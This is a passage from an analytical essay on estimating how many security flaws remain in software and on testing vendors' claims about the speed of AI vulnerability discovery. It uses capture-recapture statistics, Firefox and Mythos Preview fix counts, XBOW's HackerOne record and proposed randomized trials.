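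The removal estimate is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate with a guess in place of the overlap. If two equal searches of unrepaired software each found 78 flaws, and 57 of the second tester's flaws were new, the other 21 would be the overlap. In a removal estimate, the first tester's flaws are repaired before the second search, so nobody sees those 21. They are inferred from the drop from 78 to 57, which could also have happened because the second team was weaker or had a bad week. If the second catch is larger than the first, perhaps because the team has bought a better tool, the formula gives a negative number of flaws.

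Geer suggests that a project's published patches could serve as a series of catches. This would take little work, but the effort spent finding the flaws is unknown. The Shape of Code's *Estimating the number of distinct faults in a program* (2018) also argues that the dates when faults were first found contain too little information for most estimates of how many remain.

### HackerOne's eight thousand

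In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), Aggarwal and Singh, two managers at the bug-bounty company HackerOne, use removal estimates to argue that AI has changed our picture of how many vulnerabilities software contains. They first imagine two penetration-testing teams that find 80 and then 60 flaws, which gives an estimate of 320. They then imagine an AI system that finds 800 and then 720, which gives 8,000. From this 25-fold increase and recent results from Anthropic's models, they conclude that vulnerabilities were always dense, meaning too numerous for fixing one to matter much.

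The arithmetic is correct, but Aggarwal and Singh say openly that the AI figures are hypothetical. The 8,000 therefore isn't evidence about any real software. It also depends heavily on the exact size of the second catch:

| First catch | Second catch | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 700 | 6,400 |
| 800 | 720 | 8,000 |
| 800 | 740 | 10,667 |
| 800 | 760 | 16,000 |
| 800 | 800 | No answer |

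Finding 20 more flaws in the second search, a change of less than 3%, raises the estimated total by about 2,700. Chance alone could shift the estimate much more. If a program had 8,000 flaws and each search found a random 10% of those remaining, the first search would usually find between 4 and 156 more flaws than the second. If the first search found 800, those differences would give estimates of 160,000 and about 4,100.

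False alarms also inflate the estimate, because repairs don't remove them. If 300 of the findings in each search are false, the searches found only 500 and 420 real flaws, and the estimate drops from 8,000 to 3,125.

The real results that Aggarwal and Singh cite don't provide the data the formula needs. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser for two weeks and produced 112 bug reports, of which Mozilla confirmed 22 as CVEs, but the formula needs two searches. They also compare how often two models turned the same Firefox flaws into working attacks. The older model succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times, which is good evidence that the newer model is better at attacking, but it is not a count of flaws. Aggarwal and Singh may be right that software contains many more vulnerabilities than people thought, but their calculation only illustrates that view and doesn't test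 it.

A company could run the test on its own code by having the AI system search a frozen copy, repairing the valid flaws, and running the same system again with the same budget. Ideally, it would run the system several times at each stage to see how much the number of flaws found varies by chance. If it skipped the repairs and kept the lists separate, it could directly count the flaws that appear on more than one list, which is better evidence for the same money.

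### Several runs of one model

AI makes it cheap to add testers, so a vendor might run its system five times and use the overlap between the runs to estimate how many flaws remain. But the runs use the same model and usually the same tools and instructions, so they aren't independent and tend to miss the same flaws.

Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and the model can recognise only 40 of them, each with a 70% chance per run. Two runs find about 28 flaws each and share about 20, which gives an estimate of about 40 flaws in total. More runs only make the estimate look more certain. After five runs the system has found nearly all of the 40, and new runs return nothing but duplicates. The estimate accurately reflects how many flaws this system can find, which is useful for deciding when to stop running it, but it leaves out the other 60, which matter to an auditor.

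The phpIPAM test had this kind of blind spot, because most of the agents that failed never opened the file with the flaw. For the same reason, the many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are not evidence that few flaws remain in open-source software.

El-Emam and Laitenberger advise against pairing inspectors who look for different defects, because their findings overlap too little, or inspectors with the same specialism, because their findings overlap too much. An AI system and a fuzzer may be too different to pair, and two products built on the same model are almost certainly too similar.

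A reasonable approach is to merge all runs of one model into a single list and count them as one tester. Two vendors that use the same model should count as one tester, or slightly more at most. Auditors who used that model are not a separate tester either. Models from different companies are probably more independent, but they likely share some blind spots because they were trained on much of the same public code and many of the same advisories.

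### When a search finds nothing

Capture-recapture is uninformative when no search finds a flaw. If two searches both find nothing, Chapman's formula gives 1 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 0 flaws, no matter how well the testers searched.

The meaning of a clean result depends on recall. If a tester finds each flaw with probability r, the chance of missing all n flaws is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table shows how many flaws the software would need for the chance of a clean result to fall below 5%.

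| Recall | Number of flaws that a clean result makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 or more |
| 33% | 8 or more |
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 85% | 2 or more |

The 33% and 85% are Code-Augur's detection rates on recently disclosed flaws and on flaws from DARPA's competition, respectively. A buyer who relied on a vendor's advertised rate of 85% would conclude that the software had at most one flaw, but it could have seven if its flaws were more like the recently disclosed ones.

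Even these limits are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that misses are independent. An agent that never opens a directory misses every flaw in it. Recall also differs by type of flaw, so a clean report from a system that is good at finding memory errors is very little evidence that permission checks are sound. A clean report can be wrong even about memory errors, as it was in the Mythos scan of curl.

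A clean result is easier to interpret if someone measures recall on the buyer's own code at about the same time, using a private set of past flaws put back into the code. If the system finds 34 of 40 restored flaws and then nothing in the current version, that is fairly strong evidence that few flaws of those types remain. If nobody has measured recall, it is safer to record only that the search took place.

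### Turning the estimate into a range

A single figure such as "24 remain" looks far more certain than it is. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, argue for intervals instead and tested some based on the log-normal distribution. For Chapman's estimate, the usual formula for the variance is

s² = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))

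For the fuzzers and auditors, s is about 16, so adding and subtracting two standard errors gives a range of roughly 65 to 129. The lower end makes no sense, because the team has already found 76 flaws. The log-normal interval avoids most of this problem by putting the uncertainty on the unseen flaws only. Let D be the number of distinct flaws on the lists used, and U the estimated number missing from them. Then

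C = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + s²/U²))

and the interval runs from D + U/C to D + U × C. Here D is 58, U is 39 and C is 2.2, so the interval runs from 75 to 144. The table applies the same method to the other estimates, using the standard variance formula for each, and raises the 75 to the 76 flaws already found.

| Lists used | Formula | Estimated total | Remaining after 76 | 95% interval for the total |
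|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing and audit | Chapman | 97 | 21 | 76–144 |
| Fuzzing plus audit, and AI | Chapman | 90 | 14 | 82–108 |
| All three | Chao | 96 | 20 | 85–121 |
| All three | Jackknife | 101 | 25 | 91–117 |

The intervals overlap a great deal, so chance could explain all the differences between the estimates. But the intervals account only for chance, not for specialists, shared blind spots or badly matched duplicates, so even a narrow interval can miss the true number. In the example with 150 hard flaws, the two testers find so many of the same flaws that the interval would end far below 200.

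A team can report an estimate in these steps:

1. Name the frozen version, the scope, the search period and the types of flaw that the estimate covers.
2. Count only flaws that have passed triage, and have someone who doesn't know the estimate match the duplicates by a written rule, such as one flaw per repair.
3. Merge the runs of each model into one list, then say how many independent testers are left. With fewer than four, warn readers that the estimate may be much too low.
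4. Estimate each type of flaw separately wherever the lists share at least three or four flaws of that type. For the others, report the number found and give no total.
5. Calculate at least two estimates, for example the jackknife and Chapman's, and report the lowest and highest along with the widest interval.
6. Explain which way the errors probably run. Testers who think alike make the estimate too low, and specialists make it too high.
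7. When another tester joins later, compare that tester's new finds with the prediction and publish the result.

The team in the example could report: "We have found 76 valid flaws. We estimate that 14 to 25 more remain of the types our three methods can find, but our lists are also consistent with anything from almost none to about 70. The auditors and the AI system may share blind spots, so the true number is more likely above our estimate than below it."

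## Validating a vendor's claim of speed

An estimate of the remaining flaws tells a team how much searching is left, and a vendor may offer to do that searching ten times faster. The offer means little until the vendor specifies what the system does faster, compared with whom, at what cost and on which code. A system that produces ten times as many candidates an hour may not produce ten times as many accepted vulnerabilities, and even if it does, the team may not repair any of them sooner.

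### What faster finding does for the whole job

Suppose that a team spends 10 hours finding a typical flaw, 8 hours on triage and 20 hours fixing it, or 38 hours altogether. An AI system then cuts the finding to one hour. The job now takes 29 hours, so the team works about 1.3 times as fast. If finding took no time at all, the gain would still be less than 1.4. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

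overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example p is 10/38, or 26%, and s is 10.

Triage time depends on precision, so it may not stay at 8 hours. Suppose each candidate takes 4 hours to check and half of the team's old candidates were valid, which gives 8 hours per valid flaw. If only one in five of the AI system's candidates is valid, triage rises to 20 hours per valid flaw and the whole job takes 41 hours, longer than the original 38. A system that supplies a working test case and a draft repair might instead cut triage to 2 hours and fixing to 10. The job would then take 13 hours, almost three times as fast as the original. A buyer may therefore gain more from help with triage and repairs than from faster finding.

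Total hours measure labour, but the gain in calendar time can be smaller. If one person finds flaws, another triages them and a third repairs them, all at the same time, the team ships one repair every 20 hours both before and after it buys the AI system. In a 40-hour week, the finder used to pass on 4 flaws and now passes on 40, but the triager still clears 5 and the repairer 2, so the rest wait.

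Something similar happened to open-source projects in the spring of 2026. By late May, Anthropic estimated, it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, so the 14% understates how many would eventually be patched. Companies that own their code can move faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers not having to go through volunteer maintainers.

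### Cost per accepted finding

A faster system may also cost more for each useful result. The cost per accepted finding is everything the team spends on the search and the checking, divided by the number of vulnerabilities that survive triage:

cost per accepted finding = (V + w × (h + R × t)) / A

V is the vendor's fee plus model and machine costs, w is the hourly cost of staff time, h is the number of hours staff spend setting up and supervising the system, R is the number of reports, t is the average hours of triage per report, and A is the number of accepted vulnerabilities.

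Suppose a team pays $20,000 for a scan, and its staff, at $100 an hour, spend 40 hours setting it up. The scan produces 60 reports, which take 3 hours each to check, and 12 of them are vulnerabilities. The staff time adds $22,000, so each vulnerability costs the team $3,500. The vendor could advertise $333 per report by dividing its fee by 60. If the fuzzers and auditors would have found five of the 12 vulnerabilities anyway, each of the other seven costs $6,000.

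The formula leaves out repairs because a flaw normally takes as much work to repair however it was found. If the AI system also writes patches that the developers can use, the team should subtract the time those patches save. The buyer should also apply the formula to ten extra days of human audit and compare the two results.

### The tenfold claim of May 2026

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can fix important software before attackers have similar models. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month, and that several had reported a more than tenfold increase in their rate of finding bugs.

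The update doesn't name those partners or give their earlier rates. It cites Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, but gives no figure for an ordinary month there, so readers can't calculate the increase. The rate covers "bugs", which may include defects that break no security rule. The baseline could be fuzzers, auditors or an older AI tool. Anthropic gives no costs or staff hours, and it doesn't say what the other partners experienced. If five out of 50 saw a tenfold rise and 20 saw none, the claim would still be true.

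The month was also unusual. Partners were running a new tool on their most important systems, which held years of old mistakes, and a first pass over old code can make almost any good tool look spectacular. Suppose a team's old methods find 20 flaws a month and its developers create 25. The new system's first full scan finds 300, or 15 times the usual number. Once the team has repaired the backlog, no system can keep finding more than 25 a month, because the developers create only that many. The long-run rate is therefore at most 1.25 times the old one. A better measure for later months is how long a new flaw stays in the code before somebody finds it.

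Still, the claim is probably true of that first month for at least some partners. In 2025 Firefox, which has a large and experienced security team, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month. A similar partner that found several hundred serious flaws in one month would easily exceed a factor of ten. Cloudflare's team also thought that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Outsiders can see some of the effect in published patches. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. A count of repairs is better evidence than a count of bugs, but this increase is only about half the claimed factor of ten.

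### Firefox 148 and Firefox 150

Mozilla has published a much fuller record than the unnamed partners. *The zero-days are numbered* announced in April 2026 that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Two months earlier, a search with the older Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Anthropic's update cites this ratio of 12.3 as support for the tenfold claim.

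The model was only one of the things that changed between the two searches.

| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early Claude Mythos Preview |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic's researchers, then both companies | Mozilla, with its own software |
| How they searched | Two weeks, nearly 6,000 C++ files, JavaScript engine first | Many virtual machines at once, each searching one file |
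| Vulnerabilities fixed | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high | 14 | 180 |
| CVEs | 22 | Three bundles, shared with other bugs |

In the February work, Anthropic staff checked the first of the 112 reports by hand before Mozilla asked for the rest in bulk. Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing machines. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the team started with Opus 4.6, watched it work, adjusted the prompts, and then ran many copies in parallel. The team also connected the search to the rest of the process, from removing duplicates to shipping the fix. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, the team could simply swap the model.

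The count of 22 also leaves out much of what the older model found. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) mentions dozens of additional vulnerabilities that the team found after Anthropic's first reports and fixed in the following updates. Most of these presumably came from Opus 4.6, the model that Mozilla's system began with. If "dozens" means 36 to 60, Opus 4.6 found roughly 60 to 80 flaws. Including the flaws that Mozilla fixed in other April releases raises Mythos Preview's total to about 308. The ratio between the models then falls from 12 to about four or five. That could be too low, since Opus 4.6 had already found many of the easier flaws before Mythos Preview searched.

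Counting rules could reverse the result. Mozilla used to group the flaws its own staff found into bundles and give each bundle one CVE. Firefox 150 had three of these bundles, which together held 316 bugs, including the 271. A CVE count would therefore put the older model ahead of the newer one, 22 to 3. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw its staff find, and they warn that CVE counts alone are "not a reliable measure of security". Part of the jump in Firefox's CVE count during 2026 comes from this change.

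The gain is nonetheless real, and the best evidence for it is the number of repairs. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March. That is 14 to 21 times the 2025 rate, counted in shipped fixes rather than candidate bugs. According to Mozilla's published breakdown, apart from the 271, outsiders reported 41 of the bugs and Mozilla's staff found the other 111. About a third of those 111 came from fuzzing and other older methods, so the baseline methods were still running and found about as much as they had a year before.

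The share of findings that Mozilla rated high severity was also about the same, at 66% of the 271 and 64% of the 22. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of memory error, without building an attack, and many of the flaws would be useful to an attacker only in combination with others. It made twelve of the bug reports public early so that others could judge them. They include bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, and one, triggered only by a table with more than 65,535 rows, that fuzzers had missed for years.

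A backlog explains part of the jump. After the February search, Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* predicted a "substantial backlog" of bugs that the new methods could find in widely used software, similar to the one in the early days of fuzzing. But Mozilla was still fixing many bugs six months after Firefox 150. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, counts 167 vulnerabilities fixed in the release of 27 October, 108 of them rated high. Each release also covered less time, because Firefox had moved to a faster release cycle in September. The 167 include flaws from every source, and the models had improved again, so it's hard to say how much of the old backlog was left.

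The main unknown is labour, because Mozilla gives no count of hours. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla describes long days and advises other teams that they may have to reprioritise everything else. If security fixes took the equivalent of 10 full-time staff in an ordinary month of 2025 and 100 in April, the 17-fold rise in fixes would mean that each person fixed 1.7 times as many. Many of the contributors probably wrote only a patch or two, in which case the gain per person was much larger.

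Mozilla also wrote that it had not seen a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If so, the model's advantage was that Mozilla could run hundreds of copies of it, while such researchers are scarce and slow. I think the Firefox record is good evidence that a skilled team with a well-built system can repair over ten times as many flaws in a month, but poor evidence that Mythos Preview works twelve times faster than Opus 4.6. Mozilla could measure the difference in speed by running both models in the same software, on the January version of the code, with the same budget.

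### Why impressions of speed are weak evidence

A partner that kept no records of its old rate can only compare its current rate with its memory, or with a guess about what would have happened without the AI, and people are bad at such comparisons. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI tools.

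Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were less accurate than the developers, forecasting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers also logged the measured times themselves, task by task, yet their logs and their impressions gave opposite results. To form an impression, they had to imagine doing the same work without AI. The trial replaced that guess with a comparison to other tasks, randomly assigned to be done without AI.

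The developers' impression was off by a factor of about 1.5 (119/80), which is too small an error to explain away a tenfold claim, since it would only reduce the speedup to about sevenfold. The trial also tested early-2025 tools on coding, where progress is harder to count than accepted vulnerabilities. But it does show that a customer's sincere belief in a 20% or 50% gain is almost no evidence that the gain is real.

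METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR distrusts these figures. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured.

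A trial with security staff would have the same problem. Auditors who normally use AI will leave out the work they dread doing by hand, so someone else should choose the code to search.

### A trial that could settle it

A buyer with enough code can test a claim of speed directly. *Randomized controlled trials* (the method that medicine uses for new drugs) already exist in neighbouring work: *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) cites earlier ones of Microsoft's AI assistants for security staff and IT administrators. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 recommendations, drawn mostly from medicine, psychology and economics. They concern people who receive AI tools, so a trial of an autonomous system needs some adaptation, and nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better.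 Most of them are sensible for this purpose anyway. A trial could run like this:

1. The buyer writes a protocol and registers it publicly before anyone starts. It names one main outcome, such as the number of vulnerabilities accepted within eight weeks, the smallest gain that would justify the purchase, the analysis and the end date.
2. An engineer who will not take part divides the code into modules and pairs them by size, age and past flaws. A coin toss decides which module in each pair gets the baseline alone and which gets the baseline plus AI.
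3. Both groups get the same total budget, including set-up and triage. The baseline group spends the vendor's fee on more auditor days or new harnesses.
4. The vendor fixes the versions of its model and software for the whole trial, and logs show who used AI and where.
5. Reviewers whom the vendor does not pay triage the findings blind. Two of them rate a sample separately, so that the buyer can see how often they agree.
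6. The vendor registers each run when it starts, and the final report includes all of them, failed runs too.
7. A third party holds the assignments, logs and findings, and does the analysis that the protocol describes.

The choice between modules and weeks depends on the code. If the buyer mainly wants to check new changes, it can toss a coin each week to assign that week's changes to one group or the other. Splitting by week works badly for old code, because flaws the AI system finds one week are no longer there for the baseline to find the next.

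Dividing modules into groups has a different weakness. An auditor who sees the AI system's report on one module may look for the same mistake in another, so the baseline benefits from the AI. The buyer can use separate auditors for each group or withhold the AI system's reports from the baseline group until the end. The rules for comparing AI with human testers, such as equal access and scope, also apply here.

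Staff won't always follow the assignment. Some may skip the AI system because it is slow to set up, and others may use a chatbot on a module where the protocol forbids it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends first analysing each case by its assigned group, whatever people did. This suits a buyer, because staff who ignore the tool during a trial will probably ignore it afterwards. A second analysis can estimate the effect among those who used it.

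The seventh step is the hardest for vendors to accept, but it matters because the guidelines grade studies by openness. At successive levels, a study discloses its methods, shares its data and code, lets an outsider verify both, and is successfully repeated. The guidelines also call for studies to disclose any support from a company whose product is being tested. A vendor's white paper usually discloses some methods and nothing more. Since details of unpatched flaws can't be public, the third party can verify them privately and release the counts.

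### How many findings a trial needs

Suppose the trial ends with 20 accepted vulnerabilities in the AI group and 10 in the baseline group. If the AI system had made no difference, the split would be like 30 coin tosses, which come out at least this uneven, in either direction, about 10% of the time. The result therefore isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.9 to 4.8, so the AI group could be slightly slower or almost five times as fast.

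With the same two-to-one ratio, the trial would need 28 findings against 14 to pass the 5% level. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a much stricter 0.5% level for new claims about AI, because early studies in a young field set precedents. Passing that level would take about 52 against 26. Even if the true rate is double, the trial may show a smaller gap by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, a buyer should plan for about 70 accepted findings in all at the 5% level, or nearly 120 at 0.5%. Few companies will collect that many in eight weeks.

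Clusters of flaws, such as the six Wireshark flaws in DARPA's final, make the problem worse. If flaws come in threes, and anyone who finds one of a group finds the other two, the result amounts to about seven groups against three. Ten coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 34% of the time.

Counting repairs removes some of the repetition. To handle the rest, the analysis should compare whole modules, because the coin toss assigned modules, not individual flaws. In the simplest version, the buyer counts the pairs in which the AI module yielded more accepted findings. If the AI system wins all of eight pairs, the probability that luck alone would produce a sweep in either direction is 2 in 256, or 0.8%. For nine out of nine, the probability is 0.4%, below the stricter level. The test usually has more power if it also uses the size of each difference.

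A trial too small to prove a doubling can still disprove a vendor's claim of a tenfold gain, because large effects show up in small trials. If the system were no more productive than the baseline, a result of 10 findings against one would occur about 1% of the time, and 12 against one about 0.3%. If it were ten times as productive, a result as poor as 20 against 10 would occur only about once in 5,000 trials.

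*Principles and Guidelines* also gives a pattern for stating a result: the setting, the treatment, the size of the change, the comparison and the period. A vendor's result in this form might read: "In 20 pairs of modules from our payments system, adding the AI system for eight weeks changed the number of accepted vulnerabilities from 10 to 20 (0.9 to 4.8 times), compared with the same money spent on auditors. Other code and later versions need their own test." A vendor that can't state its claim this way probably hasn't measured the effect it claims.

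### XBOW's place on the leaderboard

Vendors offer rankings more often than trials. In 2025 XBOW, which sells an autonomous penetration tester, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, says that XBOW also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, and that this proved AI can perform at the highest level of security research.

HackerOne ranks participants by the reputation they have earned, so a system that can test thousands of websites at once can rank highly without being better or cheaper per website than a person. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* explains that the company built a scoring system to choose the most promising targets. Its security staff reviewed every report before sending it, to comply with HackerOne's policy. Neither the ranking nor the post includes the staff's hours or the computing costs, so the rank can't support a claim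 about speed.

XBOW's own figures are more useful than its rank. Of nearly 1,060 submissions, companies had fixed 130 and accepted another 303 at triage. They marked 208 as duplicates and 209 as "informative", which generally means no action is needed. Another 36 were not applicable, mostly withdrawn by XBOW's own team, and the rest were awaiting a decision. So about 49% of the reports with a decision were accepted as new. The post with these figures also says that programme owners confirmed every submission as real and actionable, which the figures contradict. The duplicates matter for a claim of speed because a duplicate normally means someone else reported the bug first. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a different total, 285 vulnerabilities.

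The result was still meaningful in 2025, because companies with no reason to flatter XBOW accepted more than 400 of its findings on live systems that it attacked without source code. Soon afterwards, HackerOne began listing individuals separately from companies and AI-driven groups. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* says that the bots did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, while individual researchers still found most of the high-impact ones. HackerOne sells access to those researchers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also publishes measures of how often a participant's reports are valid and how severe they are, and a buyer should ask for those before the rank.

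### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the kinds of evidence for a claim of speed from weakest to strongest and lists a question to ask the vendor about each.

| Evidence | What it can show | What to ask the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonial | A customer was pleased | How did the customer measure its old rate, and what did your other customers report? |
| Leaderboard place | Outsiders accepted many findings | How many reports did you send, and how many hours did your staff spend on them? |
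| Benchmark | Results on known flaws, under fixed rules | Could the model have seen the answers, and how many set-ups did you try? |
| Audited ledger | The findings were real, and when you had them | Does it include rejected reports and duplicates, and who paid the auditor? |
| Customer's repair records, before and after | Repairs rose on real code | What else changed, and how many people worked on it? |
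| Randomized trial | What the system added at equal cost | Who held the data, and where is the protocol you registered? |
| Trial repeated by others | The gain holds on other code | Which results were worse than yours? |

For a claim about speed, I rank an audited ledger below a customer's repair records because the ledger has no baseline. I would reverse that order for a claim about precision. Benchmarks also rank low for speed, because even a good recall test measures only the search, not triage or repair.

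The order isn't strict, since Mozilla's detailed records are better evidence than a trial in which half the participants refused their assignment. Most buyers will never see evidence from the bottom two rows, so they have to limit their risk in the contract. A buyer can offer to pay for each accepted vulnerability, with more for severe ones, and deduct the cost of triaging each rejected report. A vendor whose system really finds valid flaws ten times faster than the alternatives should profit from these terms.

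## Checking whether attacks become harder

Paying a vendor for each accepted vulnerability rewards finding flaws, but the buyer wants fewer successful attacks. A finding prevents an attack only if a developer fixes the flaw, the people who run the software install the fix, and attackers would otherwise have used that flaw. Suppose a vendor delivers 100 accepted vulnerabilities, developers fix 80 of them, and 60 of the fixes are installed in time. If attackers would have used 2% of those 60 flaws, the work has stopped them from using about one. A company can count how many flaws were fixed and how many fixes were installed, but nobody can observe what share of the flaws attackers would have used.

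### Six flaws or six thousand

The value of fixing one flaw depends partly on how many others an attacker could use instead. Bruce Schneier made this point in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2014), during a debate over whether US intelligence agencies should keep the flaws they found or report them for repair. If vulnerabilities are sparse, he argued, every repair helps. If they are plentiful, different countries will mostly find different flaws, so repairs barely slow anyone down.

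Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, argued that fixing one flaw removes about a sixth of them if there are six, but makes no detectable difference if there are 6,000. Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, by paying ten times any rival bid, and then publish them. Geer also warned that machine-written code might change the analysis in a direction nobody could yet predict.

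Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so fixing the easy ones would still help a lot. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) presents a third view, that flaws are sparse within a well-studied product such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes fast. Real figures fall between Geer's two examples. A later column by Geer in ;login: (2019), a magazine for system administrators, cites the code-scanning company Veracode's rate of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. At that rate, a product with a million lines would have about 100 flaws that such scanning can find, and each repair would remove 1% of them.

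The thousands of flaws that AI has recently found are spread over a great many projects, so they fit Errata Security's answer as well as they fit the view that vulnerabilities are dense. *The Knowing Machine*, by Empirical Security, a company that predicts which flaws attackers will use, treats them as proof that vulnerabilities are dense.

### Always another flaw

Spring argues from the theory of computation that software always contains more flaws. Spring imagines a checker that takes any program and any input, and labels every state the program can pass through as secure or vulnerable. To label them all, the checker would have to know whether the list of states ends, and so whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

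A real computer has limited memory, so checking every state is possible in principle but not in practice. Spring calculates that a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states. Cryptographers already consider a search through 10 to the power of 77 possibilities hopeless. Tools that prove facts about whole blocks of memory at once greatly reduce the number of states to check, but still leave far too many.

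Spring's argument doesn't fully support the conclusion. It rules out a general method for listing every flaw in every program, but a list can be complete even if we can't prove it is. A program that prints one word and stops may well have no flaws. The conclusion is still very plausible for large software, though experience is better evidence for it than computability theory.

The argument also doesn't account for the attacker's budget. Suppose a program has 6,000 flaws. Five would cost an attacker less than $1,000 each to find, 95 would cost between $1,000 and $100,000 each, and the other 5,900 would cost more. If an AI red team finds the five cheapest flaws and 45 from the middle group, and the company fixes them all, less than 1% of the flaws are gone, but an attacker with $1,000 to spend can no longer find any.

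Spring leaves open whether defenders can raise the cost of finding the next flaw above what it is worth to an attacker. As flaws become harder to find, their price should rise until somebody thinks the search worthwhile, so Spring doesn't expect people to stop looking. A higher price would still shut out attackers who can't pay it, but that gain may not last. If better models make searching ten times cheaper, a flaw that cost $10,000 to find would cost $1,000, and there would again be many flaws that are cheap to find.

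### Whether old programs run out of flaws

If repairs are using up the flaws in a program, people should report fewer and fewer of them in its old code. In 2005 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested this with a standard model from software engineering. If a program starts with N flaws and people find each one at a constant rate b, the expected number of new reports per unit of time after time t is

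rate = N × b × e^(−bt)

If the rate of finding flaws falls, the total number of flaws, N, can be estimated. A flat rate means the supply of flaws is effectively endless and two people will rarely find the same one. Rescorla found no convincing fall for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. The rate did fall for Red Hat 6.2, but there were possible explanations other than flaws running out.

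A year later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* studied OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities to the release that introduced each one, and 87 were already in the first release they studied, from May 1998. Developers fixed 39 of those 87 during the first two and a half years, 33 during the next two and a half and 15 during the last. The decline was slow, since the median lifetime of these old flaws was at least 2.6 years.

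The main weakness of this result is that nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws, so fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer people looking. The count also leaves out defences that OpenBSD added over the same period, such as randomised memory layout, which make flaws less harmful without removing them. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

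But the 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD in 2026 had been in the code for most of the years that Ozment and Schechter studied. The falling rate of discovery measured how close the methods of the time were to finding all they could, as a fuzzer's discovery probability does for that fuzzer, and a new method could still find more. The same applies to a company whose AI red team finds less each quarter, because an attacker may have a different tool.

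### How often two people find the same flaw

A repair hinders an attacker only if the attacker would have found the same flaw. The number of flaws found therefore matters only as much as the rediscovery rate, the chance that a second party independently finds a flaw within a stated time. Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read the memory of servers using OpenSSL, is a famous example of rediscovery. Nobody reported it for two years, until, as Schneier recounts, two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

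Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 attack programs that a private group had built on secret flaws. They estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of such flaws within a year, and that the flaws survive for almost seven years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly from the public records of browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that a second party found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

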